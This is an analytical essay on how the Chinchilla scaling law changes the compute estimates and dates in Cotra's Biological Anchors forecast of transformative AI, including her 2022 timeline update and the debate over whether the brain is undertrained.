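| Anchor | Median compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Uses a scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | No |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Yes |
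| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No |
| More than any anchor predicts | | 10% | No |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Both are direct estimates of total training compute that do not depend on an assumed number of parameters, so a new scaling law does not change them.

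The genome anchor assumes the same amount of compute to run the model and the same data formula as the neural-network anchors, but its parameter count is the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. Its data points last about five subjective years on average. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact model, but thinks the genome might indicate how much of a larger model's training has to involve long horizons.

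The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and the genome anchor brings the share that uses a scaling law to 75%.

### Where the exponent of 0.8 came from

The Kaplan law's advice on dividing compute makes training data grow with model size N as N^0.37 (0.27/0.73), while the Chinchilla ratio makes it grow in proportion to N, an exponent of 1. If Bio Anchors had relied on the Kaplan advice, switching to the Chinchilla exponent would have multiplied the data for a model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 by about 110. Bio Anchors used an exponent of 0.8, so the switch multiplies the data by 4.4.

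Cotra knew of the 0.37 exponent but didn't adopt it. She began with theoretical results. Most of them imply that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which she treated as a weak reason to expect an exponent of 1. She then looked at experiments. The Kaplan paper reports a second exponent, which suited her question better.

This second exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues' work on overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of a limited text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. They calculated how much text a model of a given size needs to keep a shortage of text from raising its loss, without considering the compute budget. The Kaplan law's loss exponents are 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, so D has to grow as N^(0.076/0.095), or N^0.80, for the limits that size and data place on loss to fall at the same rate.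 When Kaplan and colleagues fitted both limits together, they got slightly different constants and an exponent of 0.74. With that exponent, a model eight times larger needs 4.7 times as much data.

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper covering many kinds of supervised learning, implied a higher exponent of 1.39. Cotra gave it less weight because its experiments measured how small a dataset can be before a model of a given size can overfit it, which she considered less relevant. She chose her median of 0.8 by judgement, close to Kaplan's overfitting rule but slightly nearer to what theory predicts.

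So the Chinchilla study overturned a rule that Bio Anchors had barely used. The forecast was closer to the new advice both on how fast data should grow with model size and on the amount of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the report's formula gives 9.6 for a model of that size, about half of what Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended.

The report's exponent was also uncertain from the start. When the Chinchilla paper appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out on the AI Alignment Forum that Cotra spreads her probability broadly over exponents and puts a substantial share on linear growth or faster (Part 2, p. 39). After checking this, he thought the paper's result mattered less to the forecast than he had first supposed.

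The Chinchilla result both moves the centre of the range and narrows it for someone with such a broad distribution. At the report's median model size, an exponent of 0.37 implies about 110 times less data than linear growth, and an exponent of 1.39 implies 18 times more. Evidence for an exponent near 1 makes both extremes less likely.

### Changing only the exponent

Jacob Hilton, a machine-learning researcher, made the first estimate of the effect in a comment on nostalgebraist's post. He considered a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the time. It would need 10,000 times as much data as those models if data scales with model size to the power of 0.8, and 100,000 times as much if the exponent is 1. With the higher exponent, training would take ten times as much compute as the report had estimated. Hilton thought this would push the forecast date back by a few years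 for anyone who trusts the neural-network anchors.

The delay depends on how fast Cotra expected compute to become affordable. In her model, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and after 2025 spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Together these trends close a tenfold gap in about 2.6 years. She caps spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which it would reach in the early 2040s. From then on, a tenfold gap takes about four years to close, and longer once prices and algorithms also improve more slowly. Hilton's "few years" is right for either period.

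His factor of 100,000 was an illustration, and it is larger than the report's median implies. Scaling up GPT-3 by that factor would give a model of 1.7 × 10^16 parameters, nearly sixty times Cotra's central figure of 3 × 10^14. Her figure is 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count, so the correction is 1,700^0.2, or 4.4. Measured from Chinchilla, which is smaller than GPT-3, the correction is 5.3. At Cotra's rates of progress, a factor of 4.4 takes less than two years to make up before spending reaches its cap and less than three years afterwards.

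The choice of starting point matters because the exponent only describes how fast the data requirement grows with model size. If the exponent in the report's formula were changed to 1 and K stayed at 1,700, models of every size would need 1,700 data points per parameter. For the median model, that is nearly 800 times the original amount of data. This calculation treats a model with a single parameter as the starting point. K and the exponent have to change together because both describe the same line through the sizes that researchers had trained, and a steeper line through those sizes needs a smaller K.

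### Applying 20 tokens per parameter

The other way to update the forecast is to replace the old formula with a ratio of 20 data points per parameter. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this comes to 6 × 10^15 data points, compared with 6.5 × 10^14 under the old formula, so the data and the compute both rise by a factor of 9.2. Six quadrillion tokens is more than 4,000 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, and the calculation doesn't address whether that much useful text exists.

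The table applies the same multiplication to both corrections, using the report's figure for the compute needed to run the model and the median length of a data point for each horizon. All estimates are in FLOP.

| Horizon | Report's published median | Formula with exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1, starting from GPT-3's size | 20 data points per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 | 9 × 10^32 | 1.9 × 10^33 |
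| Medium | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^35 | 9 × 10^35 | 1.9 × 10^36 |
| Long | 10^38 | 2 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^38 | 1.9 × 10^39 |

The corrections differ because Hilton's method updates only how fast data grows with model size. It keeps the old formula's 9.6 data points per parameter at GPT-3's size and extends that ratio to larger models. Raising the ratio from 9.6 to 20 multiplies the correction by 2.1, from 4.4 to 9.2.

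The increase looks much bigger when measured from the published medians. The short-horizon estimate rises from 10^31 to 1.9 × 10^33, a factor of 190, while the medium one rises about 60-fold and the long one about 19-fold. Most of the short-horizon increase doesn't come from the change in scaling law, because the published median is already 20 times lower than the product of the report's central values. If the published medians are a better guide to what Cotra believed about data, then her distributions implied only 0.1 to 1 data points per parameter, and the Chinchilla ratio was a larger correction than the formula suggests. The formula seems the fairer baseline, since its data requirement is explicit and she uses it in her own example. The exponent-only factor of 4.4 is the same with either baseline.

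For a plain language model, where each data point is one token, the Chinchilla ratio raises the compute estimate about ninefold. Training compute is 6ND, and 6 × 3 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^15 comes to 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP under the old formula. The higher figure almost exactly matches the published short-horizon median, but that median assumes data points lasting 32 seconds, or about a hundred tokens each, so the match doesn't mean the revision has no effect.

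The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain for a model so much larger than those in the experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted law gives about 12 for a model of this size, which would raise the report's estimate by a factor of 5.6 instead of 9.2. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula gives about 310, so a forecaster who used it in 2022 would have raised the estimate by a factor of more than 140. Nearly all of that increase would have come from the faulty fit.

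### Data points that aren't tokens

A ratio measured on text may not apply to the other kinds of training that the medium and long horizons require. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained agents by trial and error on several video games and a simple image task, and discussed the implications for Bio Anchors. The best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. This means that data grew with model size N at a rate between about N^0.25 and N^1.5, a range that includes both the Bio Anchors report's exponent and the Chinchilla one.

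They warn against taking these exponents literally, because they hadn't given each compute budget its own learning-rate schedule, some of their larger models had trained for too short a time, and results in reinforcement learning are noisy. They think careful measurement might show an exponent of about 0.5 for model size in every domain, which would mean that data grows linearly with model size, but they call their evidence inconclusive.

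Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* favors linear growth more firmly. Measured exponents for images, video and other data vary widely, but the Epoch researcher who wrote the piece discounts them because the same kind of experiment had already given a wrong result for language. Chinchilla, the most careful measurement at scale, gave an exponent of 1, as several theoretical arguments predict. In a reply to a reader, he puts the chance of linear growth above 50%.

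The number of data points per parameter is much harder to carry over from text than the exponent. Hilton, Tang and Schulman found nearly the same exponent for Dota 2, a complex team video game, as for recognising handwritten digits, but a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits to be compute-efficient. They also cite earlier work in which small images required about 20 times as much training as language. Changing the exponent therefore relies on a pattern that might be general, but using 20 data points per parameter for every kind of task assumes that the ratio is the same across tasks, which nobody has observed.

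The formula accounts for harder tasks through H, on the assumption that training compute grows in proportion to the length of a data point. The digit task tested this assumption. An agent sees a random digit at each step and earns a reward for naming it correctly. The researchers can set the horizon, which is how many later rewards the learning algorithm credits to each answer. A longer horizon makes it harder to tell which answer earned which reward. The number of steps the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

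That supports Cotra's assumption for long horizons, where the proportional part dominates. For short horizons, the fixed part matters more, so cutting the horizon saves less compute than her formula implies. The test is a favourable case because each digit is independent of the last and the agent never has to explore. In most long tasks, finding useful feedback at all is part of the difficulty.

The Epoch researcher has another reason to doubt the horizon. Developers rarely train a model from scratch on a long task. They pretrain it on something with quick feedback, such as predicting text, and then do a small amount of training on the long task. Multiplying all the data by the longest horizon would therefore overestimate the compute, possibly by a lot. He suspects that shorter horizons are more relevant, but thinks nobody can estimate the right length precisely enough to improve on a broad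 distribution like the one in Bio Anchors.

### The effect on the whole forecast

The revision raises the estimates for some anchors and lowers them for others. The Chinchilla ratio requires more data than the old formula for models above about 4.4 billion parameters, and less for smaller ones. The genome anchor's model has only 750 million parameters. The old formula gives it 28 data points per parameter, so using 20 instead lowers that anchor's estimate by about 30%. Changing only the exponent, again starting from GPT-3's size, lowers it to about a third of its original value.

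| Anchors | Weight | Exponent 1 | 20 data points per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (all three) | 65% | × 4.4 | × 9.2 |
| Genome | 10% | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |
| Lifetime and evolution | 15% | unchanged | unchanged |
| More than any anchor predicts | 10% | unchanged | unchanged |

Averaged in orders of magnitude over the 90% of the weight that has a compute estimate attached, these changes raise the overall compute forecast by a factor of 2.6 for the exponent alone and 4.8 for the full ratio. At Cotra's rates of progress, that is a delay of one to three years. If the baseline is the published medians instead of the formula, the full ratio raises the average by a factor of about 26, a delay of roughly four to six years.

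The change in probability is small. The report gives an 8% chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, an average rise of about two percentage points a year. A delay of one to three years would lower the 2050 figure by two to six points.

The revision also changes the shape of the distribution. The compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, N, so training compute grew as N^1.8 under the old exponent and grows as N^2 under the new one. Over the report's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, compute estimates now span 8 orders of magnitude instead of 7.2. However, the exponent itself is now less uncertain, which narrows the distribution. Cotra had removed about a tenth of the short-horizon distribution at the low end, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative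 model. A higher estimate puts less of the distribution in that range, so the short-horizon anchor would keep slightly more of its weight.

Her reasons for the other weights mostly still hold. One argument against the genome anchor, for instance, is that it implies fast learning is so cheap that somebody should already have achieved it. The neural-network anchors imply that the video-game learner would cost $200 million, which is enough to explain why nobody had. That estimate used 22 data points per parameter, so the new ratio barely changes it.

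Other inputs move the forecast much further. Switching from the medium horizon to the short one divides the length of a data point by a thousand, which is over a hundred times the effect of the full Chinchilla correction. Algorithmic progress mattered even more for dates. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. An error of that size compounds to a factor of ten in under three years. Correcting it moves the date earlier, while the revised scaling law moves it later.

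The Chinchilla correction moves the Bio Anchors date later only if the parameter count is held fixed. nostalgebraist found this shift strange and thought the finding should bring transformative AI closer, because developers could now get better performance from the same compute. The forecast date is when a model arrives that needs as much compute to run as the brain does, however capable smaller models become before then.

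## How much did the revision count in Cotra's 2022 timeline update?

In August 2022, two years after finishing Bio Anchors, Cotra published an update to her forecast. She counted the Chinchilla result as a reason to expect transformative AI later, but her median date still moved earlier, from about 2050 to about 2040. She thought the reasons for earlier dates were "a lot stronger" than the reasons for later ones, and the size of the changes supports that view.

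### The new dates

| Probability of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, so the odds roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. In effect, she judged everything she had learned and worked out since 2020 to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Her odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5.

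These are Cotra's personal probabilities, not the output of a rerun model, though the two had been close in 2020. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world. She also worried that she might have changed her estimate too little, because a big change would make her earlier judgement look bad, or too much, because most people around her already expected transformative AI soon and she heard little criticism from anyone who thought her dates were too early.

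Cotra's probabilities are rough. Readers pointed out that she gave 10% to the years up to 2026, only 5% to the next four years, and 20% to the six after that. One suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Others questioned the drop after 2040, from almost 4% a year to 1%. Cotra replied that developers can raise spending quickly while it is low, but by the 2040s or 2050s they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars to train models and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. A reader answered that she would have to be quite sure the slowdown comes right around 2040.

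With the 2020 weights, the Chinchilla ratio moves the forecast date one to three years later, a shift about as large as the irregularities those readers found.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra listed her reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance, starting with a change in what a transformative model has to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because the automated researchers could then develop more capable systems that automate science.

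In Cotra's simplified example, people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they first had AI developers that made the field ten times faster. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, so this change lowers the parameter count that Bio Anchors takes from the brain.

The argument assumes that human labour is the main constraint on AI research. One reader objected that compute is often the bottleneck, even in small experiments. Cotra had also cited surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks as a reason for earlier dates. The reader noted that the best results on two of them, MMLU and the mathematics test MATH, came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a great deal of compute. If that is typical, automating the researchers would speed up the field by much less than ten times, and meeting the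 lower bar might not have a transformative effect.

### Shorter training tasks

The second change was to the horizon length. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently, and training it to do that might require many complete learning tasks, each lasting as long as a person would take to master the skill.

Cotra hadn't seen much evidence that this kind of training now needed less compute. Some people pointed to EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play, but she thought it was a poor comparison. It spent those hours learning basic facts about each game, such as which way a paddle moves, and she guessed a person would pick those up in 15 to 60 seconds.

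The lower bar changed Cotra's mind. A model that speeds up AI research may not need to learn new skills efficiently, because it can do work very similar to its training data. Public code and companies' internal code provide plenty of training data, and developers could add records of engineers' keystrokes or generate more examples with smaller models. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never reaches the published paper. Cotra still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but probably after less efficient coding models had accelerated AI research.

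Cotra also added a "GPT-N" anchor, for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's data points last about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor, so the new anchor needs about 1/32 as much compute for the same number of parameters and data points. The anchor allows for some training by trial and error afterwards, as long as that takes far less data than the original run.

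Applying the Chinchilla ratio multiplies this anchor's compute requirement by 9.2, but that is still only about 29% of what the old short-horizon anchor required before the revision.

### Feedback from investment

In Bio Anchors, Cotra had projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending as simple trends. By 2022, she thought the model should tie progress to research investment. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms than the old trends imply, and both will improve faster. AI systems that automate part of the research would speed up progress further, even before any of them is transformative.

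Tom Davidson, whose research Cotra drew on for this point, published a version of Bio Anchors with such feedback in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. So this one change can move the median as far as Cotra's whole 2022 update did, though her other reasons overlap with it, especially the first.

The continued success of deep learning mattered less, because Cotra had already given an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce a transformative model if developers scaled them up with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Two more years without a serious failure made her only modestly more confident.

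### Chinchilla and slow commercialisation

The Chinchilla result, by contrast, pointed to a later date. Because Cotra fixes the model's size and then calculates how much data it needs, she concluded that "we need more data than I might have thought." Training the same model on more data takes more compute.

Cotra was also somewhat surprised that companies weren't making more commercial use of language models, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. The absence of such products in 2022 suggested either that the models were less impressive than she had thought, or that turning a capable model into economic value was harder. One reader offered another explanation, that large companies were holding back products for fear of social harm and bad publicity, in which case the absence would be weak evidence about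 what the models could do.

### A factor of ten in each direction

Cotra's last listed reason for earlier dates was a correction to the price of compute. She had estimated in her report that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She now multiplied that figure by 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, a total increase of about 9.4 times. She kept her assumption that compute per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so the correction changed only the starting point.

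Cotra's price correction almost exactly offsets the tenfold increase in Hilton's example for Chinchilla. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, which delays the forecast by 8.3 years at 2.5 years per doubling. Cotra's correction brings the forecast forward by 8.1 years.

Those figures are too large for both changes because they account only for falling hardware prices. The last column below also includes Cotra's trends in algorithms and spending, assuming that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.5 years and that spending hasn't yet reached its cap.

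| Change | Direction | Factor | Years, hardware prices only | Years, all three trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | Earlier | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla, Hilton's example | Later | 10 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla, exponent only, at the report's median size | Later | 4.4 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla, 20 data points per parameter | Later | 9.2 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| One-second data points instead of 32-second ones | Earlier | 32 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
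| Short horizon instead of medium | Earlier | 1,000 | 24.9 | 7.7 |

Averaged over all the anchors, the full Chinchilla ratio raises the compute requirement by a factor of 4.8, about half the size of the price correction. The two look about equal in the table, but cheaper compute helps with every anchor, while the new scaling law leaves some of them unchanged.

If the baseline is the published medians instead of the report's formula, that factor is about 26, and the Chinchilla revision would count for nearly three times as much as the price correction.

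### How the date still moved a decade earlier

A tenfold rise in the compute requirement would delay the date only modestly, because Cotra expected the gap between required and affordable compute to close quickly. With her trends, and with spending reaching its cap in 2042, the gap shrinks about 500-fold between 2040 and 2050. To move the median from 2050 to 2040, her reasons for earlier dates had to amount to a factor of about 500, on top of whatever was needed to offset the Chinchilla revision.

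With the average Chinchilla factor of 4.8, the total is about 2,500. The price correction accounts for a factor of 9.4, leaving a factor of about 260 for everything else on Cotra's list. This is only a rough guide, since she adjusted her probabilities by judgement, but it shows that the scaling law contributes a small part of the total.

Under the Chinchilla law, a model 3.2 times smaller needs ten times less compute. Lowering the central figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters to 10^14 is a small change within the report's range of plausible sizes, but it cancels the full 9.2-fold Chinchilla increase. The same reduction in size saved less compute under the old exponent, so the new law makes the lower bar slightly more valuable.

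Shorter tasks can lower the compute requirement even more, but only for the share of the forecast that moves to them. Moving 20 of the medium horizon's 30 percentage points of weight to the short horizon, or 10 of the long horizon's 15, would lower the average requirement by about as much as the full Chinchilla ratio raises it. A moderate increase in Cotra's confidence that short tasks would be enough could therefore offset the revision.

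Cotra's list did not include a direct increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, although feedback from investment would speed it up. One reader asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, when some more recent data suggested a doubling every year. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measured rates into Davidson's model, and its median moved to 2030. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by about one year.

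## Does the revision make transformative AI look more expensive or cheaper?

By the Chinchilla study's standard, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. Training a model that size on the amount of text the study recommends would take about twelve times the compute OpenAI used. A smaller model trained on more text than GPT-3 would reach the same loss with about a third of the compute OpenAI used.

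The Chinchilla revision raises some estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI and lowers others, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. In a size-anchored estimate, the forecaster fixes the number of parameters and calculates the compute needed to train them, so the estimate rises if each parameter needs more data. A performance-anchored estimate falls, because the forecaster instead fixes a loss and calculates the least compute that can reach it, and a better balance between parameters and data reduces that amount.

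These results are compatible because they are compute estimates for different models. With the published Chinchilla constants, the twelvefold increase in compute would lower the loss from 2.00 nats to about 1.88, producing a better model than GPT-3. Whether the revision raises the estimate for transformative AI depends on whether transformative AI requires a certain model size or a certain level of performance.

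### The exchange over Bio Anchors

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, replied to Hilton's comment that the new ratio could raise the Bio Anchors estimate tenfold. He guessed that the finding should move forecasts of transformative AI earlier overall, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than earlier projections implied.

nostalgebraist agreed about the real date, unless data became hard to find, but pointed out that the Bio Anchors date would still move later, because Bio Anchors fixes the parameter count. "It's always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'," he wrote.

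Another participant thought Kokotajlo's effect was small. The date should move earlier only if the finding amounted to more progress than forecasters had already expected, and this participant didn't think it came close to several extra years' worth. In Bio Anchors, the gain would show up as a lower estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. (Bio Anchors also has a separate allowance for algorithmic progress, which raises the question of whether the gain is already in it.)

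### The compute saved at a fixed loss

Calculating the saving requires the fitted formula from the Chinchilla study's third method. As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, the formula predicts the loss for any number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), while the other two methods apply only to compute-optimal models.

Let R be the reducible loss, L − E. At the best division, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, so the two penalties always make up the same shares of R:

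A/N^α = R × β/(α+β) and B/D^β = R × α/(α+β)

Solving for N and D gives the cheapest model that reaches the target:

N = (A(α+β)/(βR))^(1/α) and D = (B(α+β)/(αR))^(1/β)

With the published Chinchilla constants, limited model size accounts for 45% of the reducible loss when compute is allocated optimally. For GPT-3 it accounts for only 20%, or 0.061 of 0.312 nats, and limited data accounts for the rest. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has 15 billion parameters and trains on 1.2 trillion tokens. Training it takes 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.14 × 10^23 for GPT-3.

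The compute saving depends heavily on the scaling law's constants. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-3's shortage of data adds only 0.13 nats to its loss instead of 0.25, so there is less to gain from fixing it. The model that matches GPT-3 with the least compute then has 41 billion parameters, trains on about 780 billion tokens and uses 61% of GPT-3's compute.

The same calculation works for a language model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the median size in Bio Anchors, trained on as many tokens as that report's formula implies. Compute figures are relative to the original training plan.

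| Original model | Same size, Chinchilla ratio | Same loss, published constants | Same loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 times | 34% | 61% |
| Language model of Bio Anchors size | 9.2 times | 17% | 76% |

In the Bio Anchors model, holding the loss fixed cuts the compute estimate by a factor of six with the published constants, but only by a factor of 1.3 with the refitted ones. Cotra's formula already assumed more data than Kaplan et al. recommended, and under the refitted law it was close enough to the optimum to waste little compute. If the refit is right, holding the model size fixed raises the estimate much more than holding the loss fixed lowers it.

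### What the Kaplan advice would have wasted

The savings are much larger relative to a developer who kept following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, writes that advice as log N = 0.73V − 5.06, where V is the base-10 logarithm of N × D.

With 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the Kaplan division gives a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 650 billion tokens. By the published Chinchilla constants, 94% of this model's reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. A model with 44 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Kaplan division uses about 51 times as much compute as necessary. At 6 × 10^30 FLOP, the factor is about 12,000.

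The waste roughly triples with each tenfold increase in the compute budget. Under the Kaplan advice, most extra compute goes into parameters, but adding parameters barely lowers the loss once the shortage of data causes nearly all the reducible loss.

| Compute spent (FLOP) | Constants | Waste with Nardo's Kaplan formula | Waste with Kaplan exponents, starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | Published | 51 times | 19 times |
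| 6 × 10^25 | Refitted | 16 times | 6 times |
| 6 × 10^30 | Published | 12,000 times | 3,900 times |
| 6 × 10^30 | Refitted | 1,600 times | 440 times |

The last column is lower because OpenAI made GPT-3 about half the size that Nardo's formula gives for its budget. Starting from the real GPT-3 therefore leaves more compute for data at every later budget.

All these figures extrapolate the Chinchilla law far beyond its data. The smaller budget, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is already 100 times the compute used to train Chinchilla and 20,000 times the largest of the study's nine fixed budgets. The Kaplan formula also gives extremely few tokens per parameter, 0.04 at that budget and 0.0002 at 6 × 10^30 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues had to drop runs with fewer than 0.4 because the Chinchilla law fitted them badly.

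*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula's predictions on the original Chinchilla runs. The formula fits the full set well, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its errors in predicting larger ones grew with the gap in compute. The factor of 12,000 therefore shows how quickly the waste would grow if the formula held, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the actual waste.

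Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, which also complicates the conclusion that a given level of performance now takes less compute. At large scales, the formula gives lower losses than the Chinchilla law, under which no model can get below 1.69 nats. For the 15-trillion-parameter model above, Nardo's version of the Kaplan law gives 1.42 nats and the Chinchilla law gives 1.91.

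A target loss of 1.6 nats takes a finite amount of compute under the Kaplan law but is unreachable under the Chinchilla law. (The two studies used different text and vocabularies, so their losses aren't exactly comparable.) Nardo concludes that the two laws can't be compared at face value, since the Kaplan law has to fail at some point. The revised training method reaches a given loss with less compute than the old method, but not necessarily with less than forecasters had believed it would take.

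### The case for fixing the size

A reader of Cotra's 2022 update objected that the Chinchilla study could only bring transformative AI closer. The reader argued that the study had found a better way to train models, while the old method still worked and developers could keep using it.

For a fixed loss, the Chinchilla revision can't raise the compute needed, because finding another way to reach a target doesn't make the existing ways take more compute. But Bio Anchors doesn't start from a recipe that is known to work. Nobody has trained a brain-sized model on 2.2 data points per parameter, let alone shown that it would be transformative. Cotra used scaling laws as evidence of how much data such a model would need. If the brain's size is good evidence of the model size required, then evidence that models need more data should raise the estimate.

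Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't tell a forecaster how much data a brain-sized model needs before it can do what a person does. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. It is the best choice for a developer who is free to change the model's size, but a forecaster who assumes a brain-sized model has already fixed the size.

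Another reader pointed out that the argument needs to assume the brain was itself trained roughly optimally. In that case, an artificial network of the same size should also get the optimal amount of data, and because Chinchilla raises that amount, the forecast date moves later. If the forecaster starts from a target loss instead, the date moves earlier, because the better scaling law lets a model reach that loss with less compute.

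The first reader accepted this but doubted that the brain was trained optimally, since people are limited in both brain size and how much they can experience. The reader also found it strange to rely so heavily on the size estimate that learning to train models with less compute would push the forecast back. This second objection has some force, because Cotra's parameter count could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and it is the one number that the calculation never adjusts.

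### Whether the brain is undertrained

Evolution faced different trade-offs from an AI developer. Doubling either the data or the parameters doubles a developer's training compute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a discussion of the Chinchilla paper that doubling an animal's data could mean doubling the length of its childhood, which makes it much more likely to die before it reproduces. A brain twice the size needs more energy, but that is plausibly a smaller disadvantage. Evolution would then favour brains that are large for the amount of data they get.

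Shah was replying to a reader who had moved his forecast earlier for a similar reason. The reader argued that if brains get too little data for their size, an artificial network with far fewer parameters might match a person after training on more data. A participant in the discussion of Cotra's update made the same argument and added that developers don't face the hard limits that lifespan and neuron speed set for a brain.

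The brain looks undertrained by the Chinchilla standard. Nardo generously assumes 100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens a word, which comes to 3.65 billion tokens. (Nardo's post mistakenly gives 5.48 million.) Dividing by Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters gives about 0.00001 tokens per parameter.

Counting only words may understate how much data the brain receives. One participant in the discussion estimated a person's total sensory input at about 10^15 bits, assuming a million bits per second for a billion seconds. At 20 bits per token, that is 50 trillion tokens, or about 0.2 tokens per parameter, still a hundredth of the Chinchilla ratio.

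But if the brain were on the Chinchilla curve, these figures would imply that matching it takes far less compute than GPT-3 used, even though GPT-3 was nowhere near transformative. By the published constants, a brain-sized model trained on 3.65 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.56 nats, worse than GPT-3's. A model with about 740 million parameters could match that loss with 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-3 used more than 2,000 times that much. If the brain-sized model were trained on 50 trillion tokens instead, matching it would take about 1.5 trillion parameters and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate therefore varies by seven orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as the brain's training data.

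The simplest explanation is that the brain doesn't follow that curve. Shah raised the possibility that biological learning algorithms are better than artificial ones and so have better scaling laws. Several other participants made the same point, since people outperform language models on many language tasks after seeing a hundredth as much text or less. If the brain learns more from each word, a smaller artificial network with a worse learning algorithm may not catch up just by training on more text.

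How much less data people need than language models is disputed. One participant noted that if people take in 10^15 bits during childhood, they learn from far more data than GPT-3, which was trained on about 6 × 10^12 bits at 20 bits per token. The reply was that most sensory data is redundant, and that people learn abstract skills mainly from about 10^10 bits of language, in a carefully chosen order, after a few years of learning from their senses.

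Another participant argued that evolution should count as training. If so, the brain's data and training compute were enormous and its size was the limit, which reverses the conclusion. But the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

Size can also matter when two models have the same loss, because a larger model learns faster from new data. One participant considered this the more important part of intelligence. On that view, a small model trained for a long time could match a larger one on everything in its training data and still be worse at learning an unfamiliar job.

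This argument was stronger in 2020 than after Cotra's 2022 update, when she no longer thought that efficient learning of new skills was essential. That weakened her reason for insisting on a brain-sized model and made it more important to ask how well a smaller one could perform.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective is more favorable to the brain-based approach. It says Cotra's anchors match AI's progress since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, though this might have been luck. It also argues that the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average of all the anchors, so dropping the others would barely change the forecast. But nobody can check the parameter count until someone builds a transformative model, and possibly not even then, if that model works very differently from a brain.

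### How 45 language models compared with the two laws

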